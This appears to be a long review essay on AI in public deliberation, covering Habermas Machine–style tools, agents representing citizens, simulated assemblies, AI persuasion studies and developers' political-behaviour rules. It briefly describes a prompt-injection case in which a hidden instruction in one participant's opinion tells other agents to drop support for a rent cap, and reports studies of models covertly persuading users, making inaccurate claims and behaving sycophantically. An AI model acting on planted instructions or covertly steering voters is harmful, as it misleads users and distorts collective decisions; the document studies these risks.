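In the basic version of Polis, participants write every statement and the software only sorts votes, so it can handle large numbers of people without rewording what they say. But participants can't exchange reasons. A landlord can vote against the cap but can't answer the person who proposed it, and two people may support inspections for opposite reasons, one to protect tenants and the other to justify higher rents. Tessler and colleagues similarly argue that voting on separate statements may miss the reasoning behind people's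 views. Their own machine collects more of that reasoning, since people write it out, but other participants see it only in the model's words.

Generative social choice, another approach that *Habermolt* describes, produces a set of statements that represent a group's opinions in proportion to how many people hold them. With five statements for 100 residents, each would represent about 20 people, so a group of that size could have its view included without persuading the majority. The residents would still have to choose among the five. Flechtner objects that this method, like the Habermas Machine, depends on a model's ability to predict what people would think of statements they have never seen. An organiser can easily test these predictions by asking the 20 residents behind each statement whether it represents them.

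## Can AI agents deliberate in place of citizens?

People using the Habermas Machine never talk to each other, but they do write their own opinions and criticise the drafts. Some researchers have tried giving those jobs to AI agents too. Agents are language models that carry out a series of steps by themselves, such as reading what others have written, replying and voting.

### Agents that represent one person

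A digital representative is an agent that takes part in a group decision on behalf of a particular person. Its main attraction is that it could represent people who don't have time to take part themselves. A nurse who works nights can't spend 18 days in an assembly on rents, then do the same for buses and schools, but an agent could attend all three. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that agents that know their users' preferences could bring far more people's views into public deliberation. Laws might then follow what people want more closely than when representatives have to guess between elections. But the paper doesn't endorse fully replacing citizens with agents.

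Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, judge a representative by its effect on the group. An agent represents a person well if the group's members value the resulting decision as much as they would have if that person had taken part, even if the agent uses different words. The researchers trained models on opinions and criticisms from 1,828 people in the Habermas Machine experiments, then had the models write criticisms on behalf of people who were not in the training data. One of these people supported a wealth tax but warned that a severe one would drive the wealthy abroad, and the larger trained model made the same point.

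Jarrett and colleagues found that when trained models wrote all of a group's criticisms, the revised statements lost little or no predicted approval. This is promising, but the approval scores came from another model, not from the people in the group. The researchers also had humans write the opinions, and they say their agents are for simulation and should not replace human accountability.

*Habermolt* describes a public platform where an agent interviews its user, keeps notes, and then joins discussions by itself, writing an opinion and ranking possible group statements. By May 2026, the platform had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes were more alike (average similarity 0.745, where 1 is identical) than opinions they wrote after interviewing the user on the topic (0.649). Only 33 opinions came from such interviews, so the comparison is rough. But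 in one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written without an interview began with the same four words, and agents with longer notes did not write more distinctive opinions. When an agent doesn't know what its user thinks about a topic such as rent control, it may be giving the model's usual answer in the user's name.

Agents also create a security problem, because each one has to read what the others write. A landlord could submit an opinion containing a hidden instruction for other agents to drop their support for a rent cap. Gudiño-Rosero (2026) studies such attacks in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, along with "digital twins" that predict Brazilians' views on proposals they have not yet considered.

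### Simulated assemblies and absent groups

The agents in a simulated assembly usually represent types of people, not particular individuals. Software gives each agent a profile, such as a 34-year-old tenant with two children, and has them argue. This takes minutes and costs little, so a government could do it in an emergency, when there is no time to convene citizens. A simulation could also preview a real assembly. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes the hope that policymakers could see which arguments come up, which groups might align and where disagreement persists. Before its rent-control assembly meets, for example, a city might discover that the briefing never mentions lodgers.

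Agents can also speak for people missing from a real meeting. In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) tried this at a three-day assembly on campus sustainability with 19 student volunteers, most of whom already cared about the subject. Software transcribed their discussion, invented three people whom the proposals might affect, such as a local shop owner, and listed what each might object to. Students said this raised points they had missed, and some added questions about the cost to small businesses to their list for the expert panel.

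One student warned that the tool could "stifle diverse voices" by becoming a poor substitute for inviting people, and suggested that it raise missing points without inventing a person to make them. Veri's *Testing LLMs as Discursive Agents in Deliberative Processes* explores a similar idea, in which models represent arguments and values. This approach is less ambitious than simulating people but easier to defend, because the students can judge an argument about a shop's costs whoever makes it, but can't tell whether an invented shopkeeper thinks like a real one.

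### How groups of agents deliberate

Flechtner reports the most detailed test of whether agents deliberate as people do, with 1,980 runs of five agents each on 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. The 11 model configurations used GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2, some both with and without extended reasoning, and included two mixed teams.

In every run, the agents answered the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) survey twice. In a third of the runs they had no discussion in between, which showed how much their answers changed without one. In another third they were told only to deliberate, and in the rest they got detailed instructions to give reasons, engage with others' arguments and avoid premature consensus. These last two groups produced 1,320 discussions.

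| Measure | People | Agents with detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion quality, from 0 to 4 | 2.98 | 2.94 (both kinds of instruction) |
| Gain in DRI | 0.099 | 0.029 |
| Average distance between members' survey answers, before | 18.8 | 6.5 |
| The same distance, after | 17.6 | 6.8 |

The human discussion score comes from the Europolis deliberative poll, and the other human figures from 407 people in the 12 assemblies. Software that imitates Discourse Quality Index coding scored the discussions. By that standard, the agents did about as well as people, and much more consistently.

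But the agents' DRI gain was only about 30% of the human gain. It was largest on a concrete local question, what to do about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. Their DRI fell on the questions of Swiss health care and begging in Uppsala.

The agents also started with about a third as much diversity as the humans. Mixing models from different companies raised the starting distance to about 9.5, still only half the human figure. Flechtner emphasises that the agents then moved slightly apart, while people converge. But the distance grew by only about 4% to 6%, and agents that start close together have little room to converge, so the low starting diversity seems more important. In the transcripts, agents rarely defended incompatible positions. In a rent-control assembly, one agent might propose exempting new buildings and another might propose a hardship fund, but probably none would insist that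 the city should not set rents at all.

### Whether the gain is statistically significant

Flechtner's text and table appear to disagree about whether the DRI gain is statistically significant. The text says that the gain does not survive Holm correction "at the topic level". This correction demands stronger evidence when a study runs several tests. But the table gives a Holm-corrected p-value of 0.015, below the usual threshold of 0.05. The abstract of *Can LLMs deliberate?*, which presents the same benchmark, reports p = 0.005 for the overall gain and also says that the effects do not survive topic-level correction. Most likely, the average gain across all 12 topics remains significant after correction, but the gains on individual topics do not.

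The table also gives a 95% confidence interval for the average gain, from −0.004 to 0.076, which includes zero. This is compatible with the p-value, which comes from shuffling the conditions within the 12 topics and so tests whether instructions and discussion made a difference on those topics. The interval comes from resampling the topics themselves, so it shows how much the result might change with other topics. The agents probably improved a little on these 12 topics, but they might not on another 12, and running each topic more often would not resolve that uncertainty.

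The method may also have made the agents less likely to change their minds. The second survey showed them their earlier answers and asked for updates. When Jang and colleagues added a single line reminding agents of their starting positions, the agents changed their minds far less often.

### Adding disagreement with personas

The agents may have been so alike because they all got the same instructions. Flechtner tested this in a 60-run pilot covering three topics and two models. Software sorted each assembly's real participants into five clusters by the views they held before deliberating. A language model described each cluster's outlook, and each of the five agents used one description as its persona.

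Starting diversity rose from about 7.5 to 27.7, well above the human level, but the DRI did not improve (its estimated change was −0.058, which could easily be chance). Among people who deliberated on these topics, agreement rose more on policies (0.104) than on the underlying considerations (0.077). Among the agents, agreement rose on considerations (0.066) but not on policies (−0.008).

Flechtner concludes that the agents tended to adjust their reasons to fit their preferences, but the figures don't quite show that. An agent playing a landlord might accept that eviction is terrible for families and still oppose a cap, as many real landlords do.

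The pilot's design may explain part of the result. Each agent was told to keep to its viewpoint in both the discussion and the surveys, which made it less likely to change its position. The clusters also varied greatly in size, but each got one agent. On energy policy, two of the five clusters contained 24 of the 29 participants. The pilot is therefore good evidence that adding disagreement isn't enough, but it offers only weak evidence about how agents would behave with better instructions and a more realistic mix of views.

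### Comparisons with real citizens

Kreia Umbelino and Veri (2025) compared 54 models with 526 people across 24 deliberations. Flechtner reports that the models averaged 0.18 on the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) and the people 0.34. People scored higher in 19 of the 24 cases. They consistently outscored 23 of the models and were about level, on average, with the other 31. The comparison favours the people because they had already deliberated, while the models had neither deliberated nor read a transcript.

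In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) tested whether models change their views as people do. They gave five models the profiles of participants in America in One Room, the 2019 deliberative poll in Dallas, and asked these personas about the opposing party before and after a balanced briefing. On a scale from 0 to 10, the real participants became 0.21 points less hostile, while GPT-5.1's personas became 0.50 points more hostile. The personas of Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 became 1.04 to 1.42 points less hostile, about five to seven times the human change. DeepSeek V3's hardly changed.

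The real participants had a whole weekend of discussion and the models had only the briefing, so some difference was likely. But Wali and Tayyab also replaced the briefing with encyclopedia articles on subjects such as pasta, gardening and chess. After reading these, the GPT-5.1 and Gemini personas became 0.75 points less hostile to the other party, more than three times the change in people after the Dallas weekend. The briefing's arguments could not have caused this change, because these personas had not read them.

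Jang and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-6-sol and Claude Haiku 5.5. They first asked 640 Korean personas eight policy questions from national surveys. Within demographic groups, GPT-6-sol's answers differed from the survey results by an average of 29 percentage points. When the surveys showed one group supporting a policy more than another, GPT-6-sol's personas showed the same group as more supportive in only 49 of 110 comparisons, which is no better than guessing.

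The personas then debated in groups of six, and between 35% and 50% of them changed sides. When each agent saw only its own earlier remarks, the groups still ended up with nearly the same positions on average in five of the six models. People also change their minds without discussion, as the Europolis participants did before they reached Brussels, but the agent debates give little sign that hearing other agents adds anything.

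The most direct test used a 2017 deliberative poll on whether South Korea should finish building two nuclear reactors. Jang and colleagues gave 498 agents the age, sex, province, occupation and party of real survey respondents. Among people who took a side, 57% of the real panel wanted to resume construction at the start and 59% at the end. The agents' initial support ranged from 29% to 89%, depending on the model. After debating, most agents favored stopping, whichever of the six models was used, so a government relying on them to predict the panel's decision would have expected the wrong result.

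### What better models could change

The empirical objection to using agents in place of citizens is that agents don't reason or change their minds as citizens do. That may change as models improve. Flechtner's models date from late 2025, and developers have released stronger ones since. Jang and colleagues used newer models, but they switched off extended reasoning and gave the reactor agents only five facts about each person. A current model that had interviewed someone for an hour might do much better.

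General progress in AI may not be enough, though. Kreia Umbelino and Veri found that larger, newer and reasoning models did not systematically do better. Flechtner suggests that models start out alike because they learn from overlapping text and go through similar training. A more capable model could have the same problem. Jarrett and colleagues addressed this problem more directly by training on individuals' own words. The evidence therefore counts against off-the-shelf models with short profiles, but applies much less to agents trained to represent particular people.

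Accurate agents could still have unequal influence. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), agents divided a budget among four priorities in 5,947 simulated discussions. An agent pulled the result further towards its persona's wishes if it wrote longer messages, cooperated less, asked for specific numbers or spoke later. Of the five underlying models tested, Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and Mistral Large the least. If residents brought their own agents to a rent-control assembly, a landlord whose agent ran on a better model and was told to concede little could have more than a fair share of influence over the outcome.

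### Authorisation and taking part

Suppose all of this were fixed, and the city built an agent for each of 100 residents that voted exactly as the resident would have voted after two weekends of argument. The city would have an accurate forecast of their votes, but the residents would not have agreed to let the agents decide for them, and no tenant would have had to answer a landlord. Greater accuracy can't remove this objection, because it is about who made the decision.

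Consent can partly answer this objection. Someone who sets up an agent, talks to it about rents and sends it to an assembly has authorised it in a way that nobody authorised the invented shopkeeper. But consent means less if people never check what the agent does. *Habermolt* users can edit anything their agent writes, and a weekly email shows them something to review, yet only 8 of 91 had ever revised an opinion. Perhaps the agents were usually right, but people who don't look can't know that. Even correcting an agent's notes doesn't change the opinions the agent has already submitted in other discussions.

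People also don't become participants in a deliberation by consenting to have an agent speak for them. In a second experiment by Anthis and colleagues, 746 Americans helped set budgets for AI safety in several ways. They rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 when they joined the discussion themselves and 6.9 when an agent spoke for them. How accurately they thought the agent had represented them explained almost none of the difference. Some complained that they had no agency.

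However, participants rated the two processes about equally fair, and rated both higher than giving their views to a single AI that wrote the policy alone (6.1). Those who joined in themselves were talking to four AI agents, not to other citizens. Participants split evenly when Anthis and colleagues asked them to compare an agent with a discussion among humans, which they had not tried.

Most people never take part in public deliberation, and defenders of agents can cite this in their favour. In a city of a million, an assembly of 100 leaves out nearly everyone, and elected councillors decide most things without asking residents. But councillors can lose their seats, assembly members have to live with the policies they recommend, and other residents can question both about their reasons. An agent has nothing at stake, and its user may be unable to explain an argument they never heard.

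How much this matters depends on what the city does with the result. If it uses a simulation only to find gaps in a briefing, it takes no decision away from anyone, and if the simulation raises an argument that no resident holds, the assembly loses a few minutes. If the city announces that the public has deliberated and now supports a cap, it is claiming a judgment that nobody made. The nurse on night shifts is the hardest case, because the assembly might not hear from them without an agent. The city could treat the agent's contribution like a written comment and leave the voting to people who heard the arguments. The nurse would approve the comment before it was submitted, and the members would then weigh it.

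## How should a general-purpose assistant answer political questions?

Members of an assembly have agreed to spend their weekends on rent control, while someone who asks a chatbot about it on the bus has made no such commitment and may have only two minutes.

Suppose the city holds a public vote on its rent cap, which would limit yearly increases to 3% in buildings more than 15 years old. A voter asks the assistant, "How should I vote on the rent-control measure?" The assistant can tell the voter how to vote, refuse to answer, or help the voter decide.

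### Three replies to one voter

An assistant might give a verdict such as "vote no, because caps tend to reduce the number of flats for rent". This answers the question, takes five seconds to read, and states its position openly, so the voter can disagree with it. But someone who cares most about letting current tenants stay could accept the same evidence and vote yes. The assistant has weighed these priorities and reached a conclusion for the voter without any information about which matters most to them.

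A refusal, such as "I can't advise on how to vote", can't mislead anyone about rents, but it is nearly useless to a voter who doesn't know that the measure exempts newer buildings. OpenAI has rejected blanket refusals. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* quotes an earlier edition of the company's rules as saying that "refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda." That goes a little far, because an assistant that refuses every ballot question hardly has an agenda, but its refusals still help the landlords if only they can afford leaflets.

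In the third reply, the assistant explains the cap and the exemption in two sentences. It then gives the best argument for each side: a cap protects tenants from rent increases that would force them out, but it may leave fewer flats for people still looking. It asks the voter which matters more to them, links to the text of the measure and the official statements for and against, and suggests talking to a tenant and a landlord.

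This reply leaves the voter to weigh the issue and reach a conclusion, but it has faults. A voter in a hurry may close the app before reaching the end. The question about values offers only two options, so it doesn't help a voter whose main worry is that landlords will stop doing repairs. If the assistant gets the exemption wrong, the voter may be less likely to check because the rest looks fair.

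It is still the best default of the three, unless giving people facts and arguments amounts to telling them how to vote, which research on persuasion suggests it sometimes does.

### Why informing and steering are hard to separate

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models try to change the minds of 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a model for about nine minutes on average, and rated it again. The researchers randomly varied the models' instructions. Models told to argue with facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Telling models to appeal to people's moral values worked less well than that basic instruction, and tailoring the arguments to the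 individual added less than a point.

Facts, in other words, were the most effective way to persuade. Each additional checkable claim went with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

The extra claims were often wrong. Fact-checking software rated 81% of 466,769 claims as accurate. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue from facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, of which nine or ten were inaccurate. Only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Inaccuracy seems to be a by-product of this approach rather than the reason it works, because a model told to make things up was no more persuasive.

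Requiring accuracy helps prevent an assistant from promoting false beliefs, but it does less to prevent one-sided arguments. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that models could increase people's belief in a conspiracy theory as well as reduce it. Telling the models to give only accurate information made them much less effective at promoting conspiracies, because it's hard to argue for a false theory with true statements. The same instruction would do much less to restrain a model arguing about rent control, where a completely one-sided case can consist of true statements.

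All of these models were told to persuade, whereas the third reply is meant to inform. The difference may be small in practice. In *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with a model. Some models were told to change the person's mind and others to inform without persuading. Both reduced belief by about the same amount, and only a model told not to use evidence and reasoning did much worse. But the models told to inform still gave counterarguments, so the instruction changed their goal more than the content of their replies.

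A model can shift people's opinions even when it hasn't been told to take a side. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 616 people, most of whom spoke with GPT-4o for about ten minutes about whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. Models told to hold a position shifted opinion towards it, but people who talked to a model with no assigned position also became more favourable to feminism. Nearly all the conversations were sycophantic, which affected how people experienced them but was not linked to how far their opinions moved. The study covers one topic and one older model, so other assistants may not have the same effect.

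An assistant can shift someone's opinion without steering them. In the British learning experiment, a search engine moved people's views about as far as a chatbot did. If the facts about rents favour one side, an honest answer will move people that way. Whether the voter could judge what they were told matters more than whether their opinion moved. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which relies on deception. The distinction is sensible, but people can only reject a reason if they have time to inspect it.

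### AI against expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, got about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Letting debaters practise against the AI and study what it would have said narrowed the gap but did not close it.

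The AI's advantage over the coached debaters did disappear when the researchers limited it to about 50 words every 90 seconds, a pace a debater might manage. It normally wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly. Under the limit, the number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Conversations typically lasted around 14 minutes, so the unrestricted AI made a checkable claim roughly every 23 seconds.

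Nobody can check claims at that rate, and the people in the study didn't seem to notice which ones were false. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

This suggests that an assistant should answer the voter briefly, with a few important facts and a source for each. *Just the Facts* is compatible with this. Halving the length of its replies didn't make them less effective, but they were still long, whereas the debating experiment cut replies by more than 80%. Very short replies, however, may leave no room for the other side.

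The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted people again, typically ten months later. This is less reassuring for a referendum, because someone who asks the day before will vote before the effect fades.

### Eight weeks of ordinary use

In everyday life, people don't have to talk politics with a chatbot for 14 minutes. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For one group, it covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had the ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

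Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question, and the single open conversation moved it by 21. These are shares of people, so they aren't comparable with the points on Hackenburg's agreement scale. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and argues that the persuasion found in studies has not carried over to the real world.

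This is good evidence that a slanted assistant won't gradually convert people who use it for recipes and emails. It is weaker evidence about the voter on the bus, who has raised the subject and wants advice. That voter is more like someone in the open conversation, except that the assistant isn't supposed to persuade them. The effect of an ordinary answer is probably between 1 and 21 points, a range too wide to settle whether verdicts are harmless.

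Telling people beforehand that a chatbot intends to persuade them may reduce its influence, but the results conflict. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), such a warning made the chatbot less persuasive on all 60 British policy issues tested. In *Just the Facts*, the same kind of warning made no real difference, perhaps because the subject was different. A warning may give people a reason to discount arguments for a policy, because they know the speaker could have chosen others, but do little to weaken a specific fact that contradicts a conspiracy theory.

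### What developers' rules require

OpenAI announced on 29 October 2026 that it had reorganised its Model Spec, the published rules for its models, around five values, including honesty and human agency (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

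Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passage most relevant to the voter. In it, OpenAI warns that a model which follows instructions only literally will fail people in situations they didn't anticipate, but a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment". OpenAI says the model should instead raise information or consequences the person may have overlooked and help them reflect. It must not treat its guess about what they will eventually decide as a decision they have made.

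This supports the third reply fairly directly. In an earlier edition, OpenAI had already told its models not to steer users' political opinions in pursuit of an agenda. Mowshowitz compared the new edition with the earlier one and found them similar in philosophy and practice, so this principle probably still applies.

Anthropic has more specific rules about politics. Fortune (2025) reports that the system prompt for its assistant, Claude, included instructions to avoid unsolicited political opinions and persuasive rhetoric, and to use neutral terms. Claude should also be able to pass the "Ideological Turing Test", which means describing a view so well that people who hold it would think one of them had written the description. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have, compares Claude's position to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil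 servant, who serves people of all political views. By default, Claude shouldn't volunteer opinions on divisive issues. If asked for its opinion, Claude can decline to give it while acknowledging that it has one. But where the evidence is clear, Anthropic wants Claude to say so and not create a false balance.

If the voter asks only for information, the two sets of rules should produce much the same answer. The answers may differ if the voter insists on a verdict. OpenAI's rules start from what the user is trying to do, which favours giving the voter something to act on, while Anthropic's start from professional reticence, which favours withholding a verdict.

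They also leave open how much an assistant should challenge people. Fortune reports that Anthropic trained Claude not to push users to "challenge their perspectives". That's understandable in a product for everyone, since many people would resent a lecture. But the reflection assistant that improved group discussions worked partly by asking people how their opponents reasoned. An assistant could offer a challenge without pushing it, such as by ending its reply with "Would you like the strongest argument against your view?"

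### Where the behaviour can be set

A developer can write down any of these rules, but voters will notice them only if the model follows them. An assistant's political behaviour can be set in four places.

| Where | Who controls it | How firmly it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Published rules | The developer | They have no effect on the model until the developer trains it on them, but outsiders can hold the developer to them |
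| Training | The developer | Users can't switch it off, though unusual wording can get round it and the next version may differ |
| System prompt | Whoever runs the product | It applies to every chat in that product and to none elsewhere, and its author can change it in minutes |
| User settings | The user | They hold until the user changes them, within the limits above |

Published rules affect behaviour mainly through training. Anthropic uses its constitution at several stages of training, and Claude uses it to generate training examples, but the company admits that Claude may still fall short of it. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six developers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84% on an earlier version of Anthropic's constitution. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 79% and did worse on avoiding political manipulation, although OpenAI's models were relatively good at presenting varied political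 opinions. These models are old, and newer ones probably comply better, but publishing a rule does not guarantee that a model will follow it.

Training can also change political behaviour without any change to the rules. In Hackenburg's 2025 experiments, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and the share of its claims that were accurate was about 13 points lower. The researchers attribute this to differences in training. Tests for even-handedness may not reveal such a change. Claude and Grok had nearly identical scores on Anthropic's test, yet *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that Claude models were the most persuasive of the seven tested and Grok the least.

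Whoever controls an assistant's training also decides what counts as neutral. Anthropic rewards Claude for neutral answers, which can include lines about respecting "the importance of traditional values and institutions". The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* describes this as adapting Claude to current political demands in the United States. The tests that found a leftward lean in most assistants suggest that some correction was reasonable. But the criticism has some force, because voters can't tell whether a change like this corrects a bias or gives in to political pressure.

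A system prompt is easier to inspect and replace, which is both a strength and a weakness. A city could use one to limit an assistant to answering from the official voter guide. A landlords' association could use another to make the same model argue against the cap, and the developer would have to specify in its published rules whether that is allowed.

### Is it paternalistic to withhold a verdict?

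An adult who asks a lawyer or a friend for advice expects to get it. A voter who asks an assistant about a ballot measure may have read about it for an hour, found both sides plausible, and want a second opinion. If the assistant replies with a question about the voter's values, this can feel like a condescending refusal to help. Newspapers and parties often tell people how to vote, and few people think this insults voters.

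The usual reply is that one assistant answers millions of people. Suppose 200,000 people vote on the rent cap and 10% of them ask the same assistant how to vote. That is about the share of American adults who had used or planned to use AI to decide whom to vote for. The assistant tells all 20,000 to vote no, and one in twenty switches from yes to no. Those 1,000 switches move the margin by 2,000 votes, or one percentage point, which would be enough to decide a close vote. If the same 20,000 people asked their friends, the advice would differ and much of it would cancel out.

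When an assistant gives the same political advice in 20,000 private chats, nobody outside them can see it and respond. A newspaper endorsement also gives many people the same advice, but it is public, so a tenants' union that disagrees can publish a reply the next day.

The argument from scale also answers the charge of paternalism, which means restricting people for their own good. A developer that withholds verdicts because uniform advice could swing a referendum is protecting everyone else who has a vote. The charge does apply to a developer that withholds them because it thinks voters should do more of their own thinking. OpenAI avoids this justification, at least officially. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that OpenAI's models follow a chain of command, from OpenAI to developers to users, and don't pursue the company's own idea of the social good.

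But scale can't justify an unhelpful answer. Suppose the voter responds, "I rent, but my daughter is looking for a flat. Just tell me." The assistant could say that voting yes makes sense if staying in the current flat matters most, and that voting no makes more sense if the daughter's search does, because most studies find that strict rent caps reduce supply. It could add how confident it is that this cap, with its exemption for newer buildings, would do the same. The voter gets a usable answer, and voters with different priorities get different ones. Each voter still has to decide which priority comes first, since only they can know that.

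This conditional answer still has the problem of scale. If the assistant overstates the effect on supply, it will mislead every voter who cares about newcomers, and all in the same direction. Picking the wrong two arguments as the best would also mislead voters in the same direction. A developer could reduce this risk by publishing its standard answer to each major ballot question a few weeks before the vote, so that both campaigns could object.

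The hardest case is a voter who has heard all this and still wants to know how the assistant would vote. On a ballot question, it seems right for the assistant to decline, as long as it admits that it is declining. The voter loses little, because plenty of other people will tell them how to vote, but an assistant that gave every voter the same answer could change the result for the whole city.

### Defaults that users can change

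Much of the dispute over paternalism disappears if people can change how the assistant answers. Mowshowitz explains that OpenAI's Model Spec has several levels of authority. Users can explicitly override user-level principles, and even an implied preference can override guidelines, which are weaker defaults. Neither users nor developers can override the top-level rules.

A voter could reasonably choose to get only the facts, to skip the questions about values, to hear the case against their own view first, or to get a conditional answer straight away. They should not be able to switch off accuracy by accident, for example by asking for a "confident" tone. A company that deploys the model to persuade people should not be able to hide that purpose. The landlords' association could still offer its chatbot, but would have to introduce it as an advocate.

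Memory makes answering political questions more difficult. Mowshowitz summarises the new Spec's advice on using information from earlier conversations to understand what people want as doing so silently or naturally where possible. That's helpful when the assistant remembers that someone is vegetarian. But if it remembers that a voter complained about a landlord in March and therefore puts the tenants' case first, the voter has influenced the answer without knowing it. On political questions, the assistant should either say when it is using something it remembers or not use it.

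Most people will probably never change these settings, just as few *Habermolt* users revised what their agents wrote, so the default matters more than the range of options. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave. They largely agreed with the existing Spec, and OpenAI changed some of it where they didn't. This is better than deciding alone, but a survey collects first impressions, which was Fishkin's objection to ordinary polls. How an assistant should answer millions of voters is a public question, and a developer could put it to a mini-public that hears from both campaigns before choosing the default.

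## How could an assistant's effect on public judgment be tested?

Suppose a developer publishes its assistant's standard answer on the rent-cap vote, and a survey finds that 6% of the voters who read it changed sides. That figure doesn't show whether the answer informed them or misled them. Aiming for zero would also be a mistake. Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt point out in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* that a model rewarded for leaving opinions unchanged might prevent people from changing their minds even when they want to. A test therefore needs a standard for how opinions should change that both tenants and landlords accept before seeing the result.

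### Deliberative polls as the standard

Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, propose comparing a model's influence with the results of deliberative polls. If people who discuss a policy with a model change their minds in the same direction as people who deliberated about it for a weekend, that is some reason to think the model's influence is benign.

Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American polls conducted between 2019 and 2023 with 2,460 participants in total. Twenty-nine are about taxes, benefits, energy and voting, and the other 36 are about chatbots, such as whether they should use a person's past conversations. The researchers then recruited 4,088 Americans online and randomly assigned each to one of 12 topics and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three-quarters of the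 recruits discussed the topic with the model, and the rest chatted with it about travel. To test the models' default behaviour, the researchers gave those discussing policy only one instruction, not to reveal their name or maker. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average.

About 44% of the people who discussed a policy said that the conversation had changed their views. For each proposal, Hewitt and colleagues compared the average shift after these conversations with the average shift in the original poll. The two were positively associated, both for American policy and for chatbots, and also within groups defined by party or by initial opinion. They detected no association among people who had chatted about travel, but that group had only about 85 people per topic, compared with about 255 in the policy group. Its averages were therefore much noisier, which would make an association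 harder to detect.

The six models had similar effects on opinion, and no difference between them was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. But only about 43 people discussed each of the 12 topics with each model, so the study could have missed small or moderate differences. Participants rated GPT-5 below the other models on most measures of how accurate, compelling and enjoyable it was, but it changed opinions about as much, so users' ratings are a poor guide to a model's influence.

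### Where the chatbots and the polls differed

In the polls, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points on a 0-to-10 scale, but it barely changed (+0.03) after the chatbot conversations. Hewitt and colleagues had not planned this comparison in advance, but they found a similar pattern in one they had planned. The spread of opinion, measured by the standard deviation, fell by 0.13 in the polls and rose by about 0.1 after the conversations. Some of that rise may come from answering the same survey twice, because the difference from the travel group was not statistically significant.

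Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may explain the contrast, though they haven't tested this. The suggested opening message may have encouraged sycophancy by asking the chatbot to help the person explore their own views.

A simpler explanation is that nobody in the chat disagreed with the participant. In Li and colleagues' experiment on AI-guided reflection, people talked to the assistant and then met two others for a discussion. During the discussion, the gap between the most extreme opinions in each group shrank by an average of 0.56 points on a 7-point scale, compared with 0.37 points in groups that had only watched a video. Meeting other people narrowed differences with or without AI, and an experiment that ends with the private chat can't detect this.

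The comparison is also between ten minutes and a whole weekend, so it doesn't show what a weekend with an assistant or ten minutes with a stranger would do.

### Does a similar shift mean legitimate influence?

Suppose a deliberative poll lowers average support for a rent cap from 6.0 to 5.2 because participants hear from people who are still looking for a flat. An assistant could produce the same fall by falsely telling everyone that caps have halved construction in every city that tried them, but only the poll's participants would have had a good reason to change their minds. Kroner Dale and colleagues acknowledge that a model may move people in the right direction by using faulty arguments or presenting only one side.

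A correlation also doesn't measure the size of opinion changes, so a model that moved people three times as far as the poll did on every proposal would get a perfect score. And averages don't show whose opinions changed. Goyal and colleagues make a similar point about deliberation, where very different patterns of individual change can leave a group with the same distribution of opinion.

A shared political lean could also produce a match. If models and polls both tended to move people left, their shifts would correlate whatever arguments people had heard. This is probably not the whole explanation, because deliberators moved right on some proposals in the benchmark. Many Democrats in Dallas, for example, turned against the savings bond for newborns, and a model that just favoured left-wing policies would have missed that shift.

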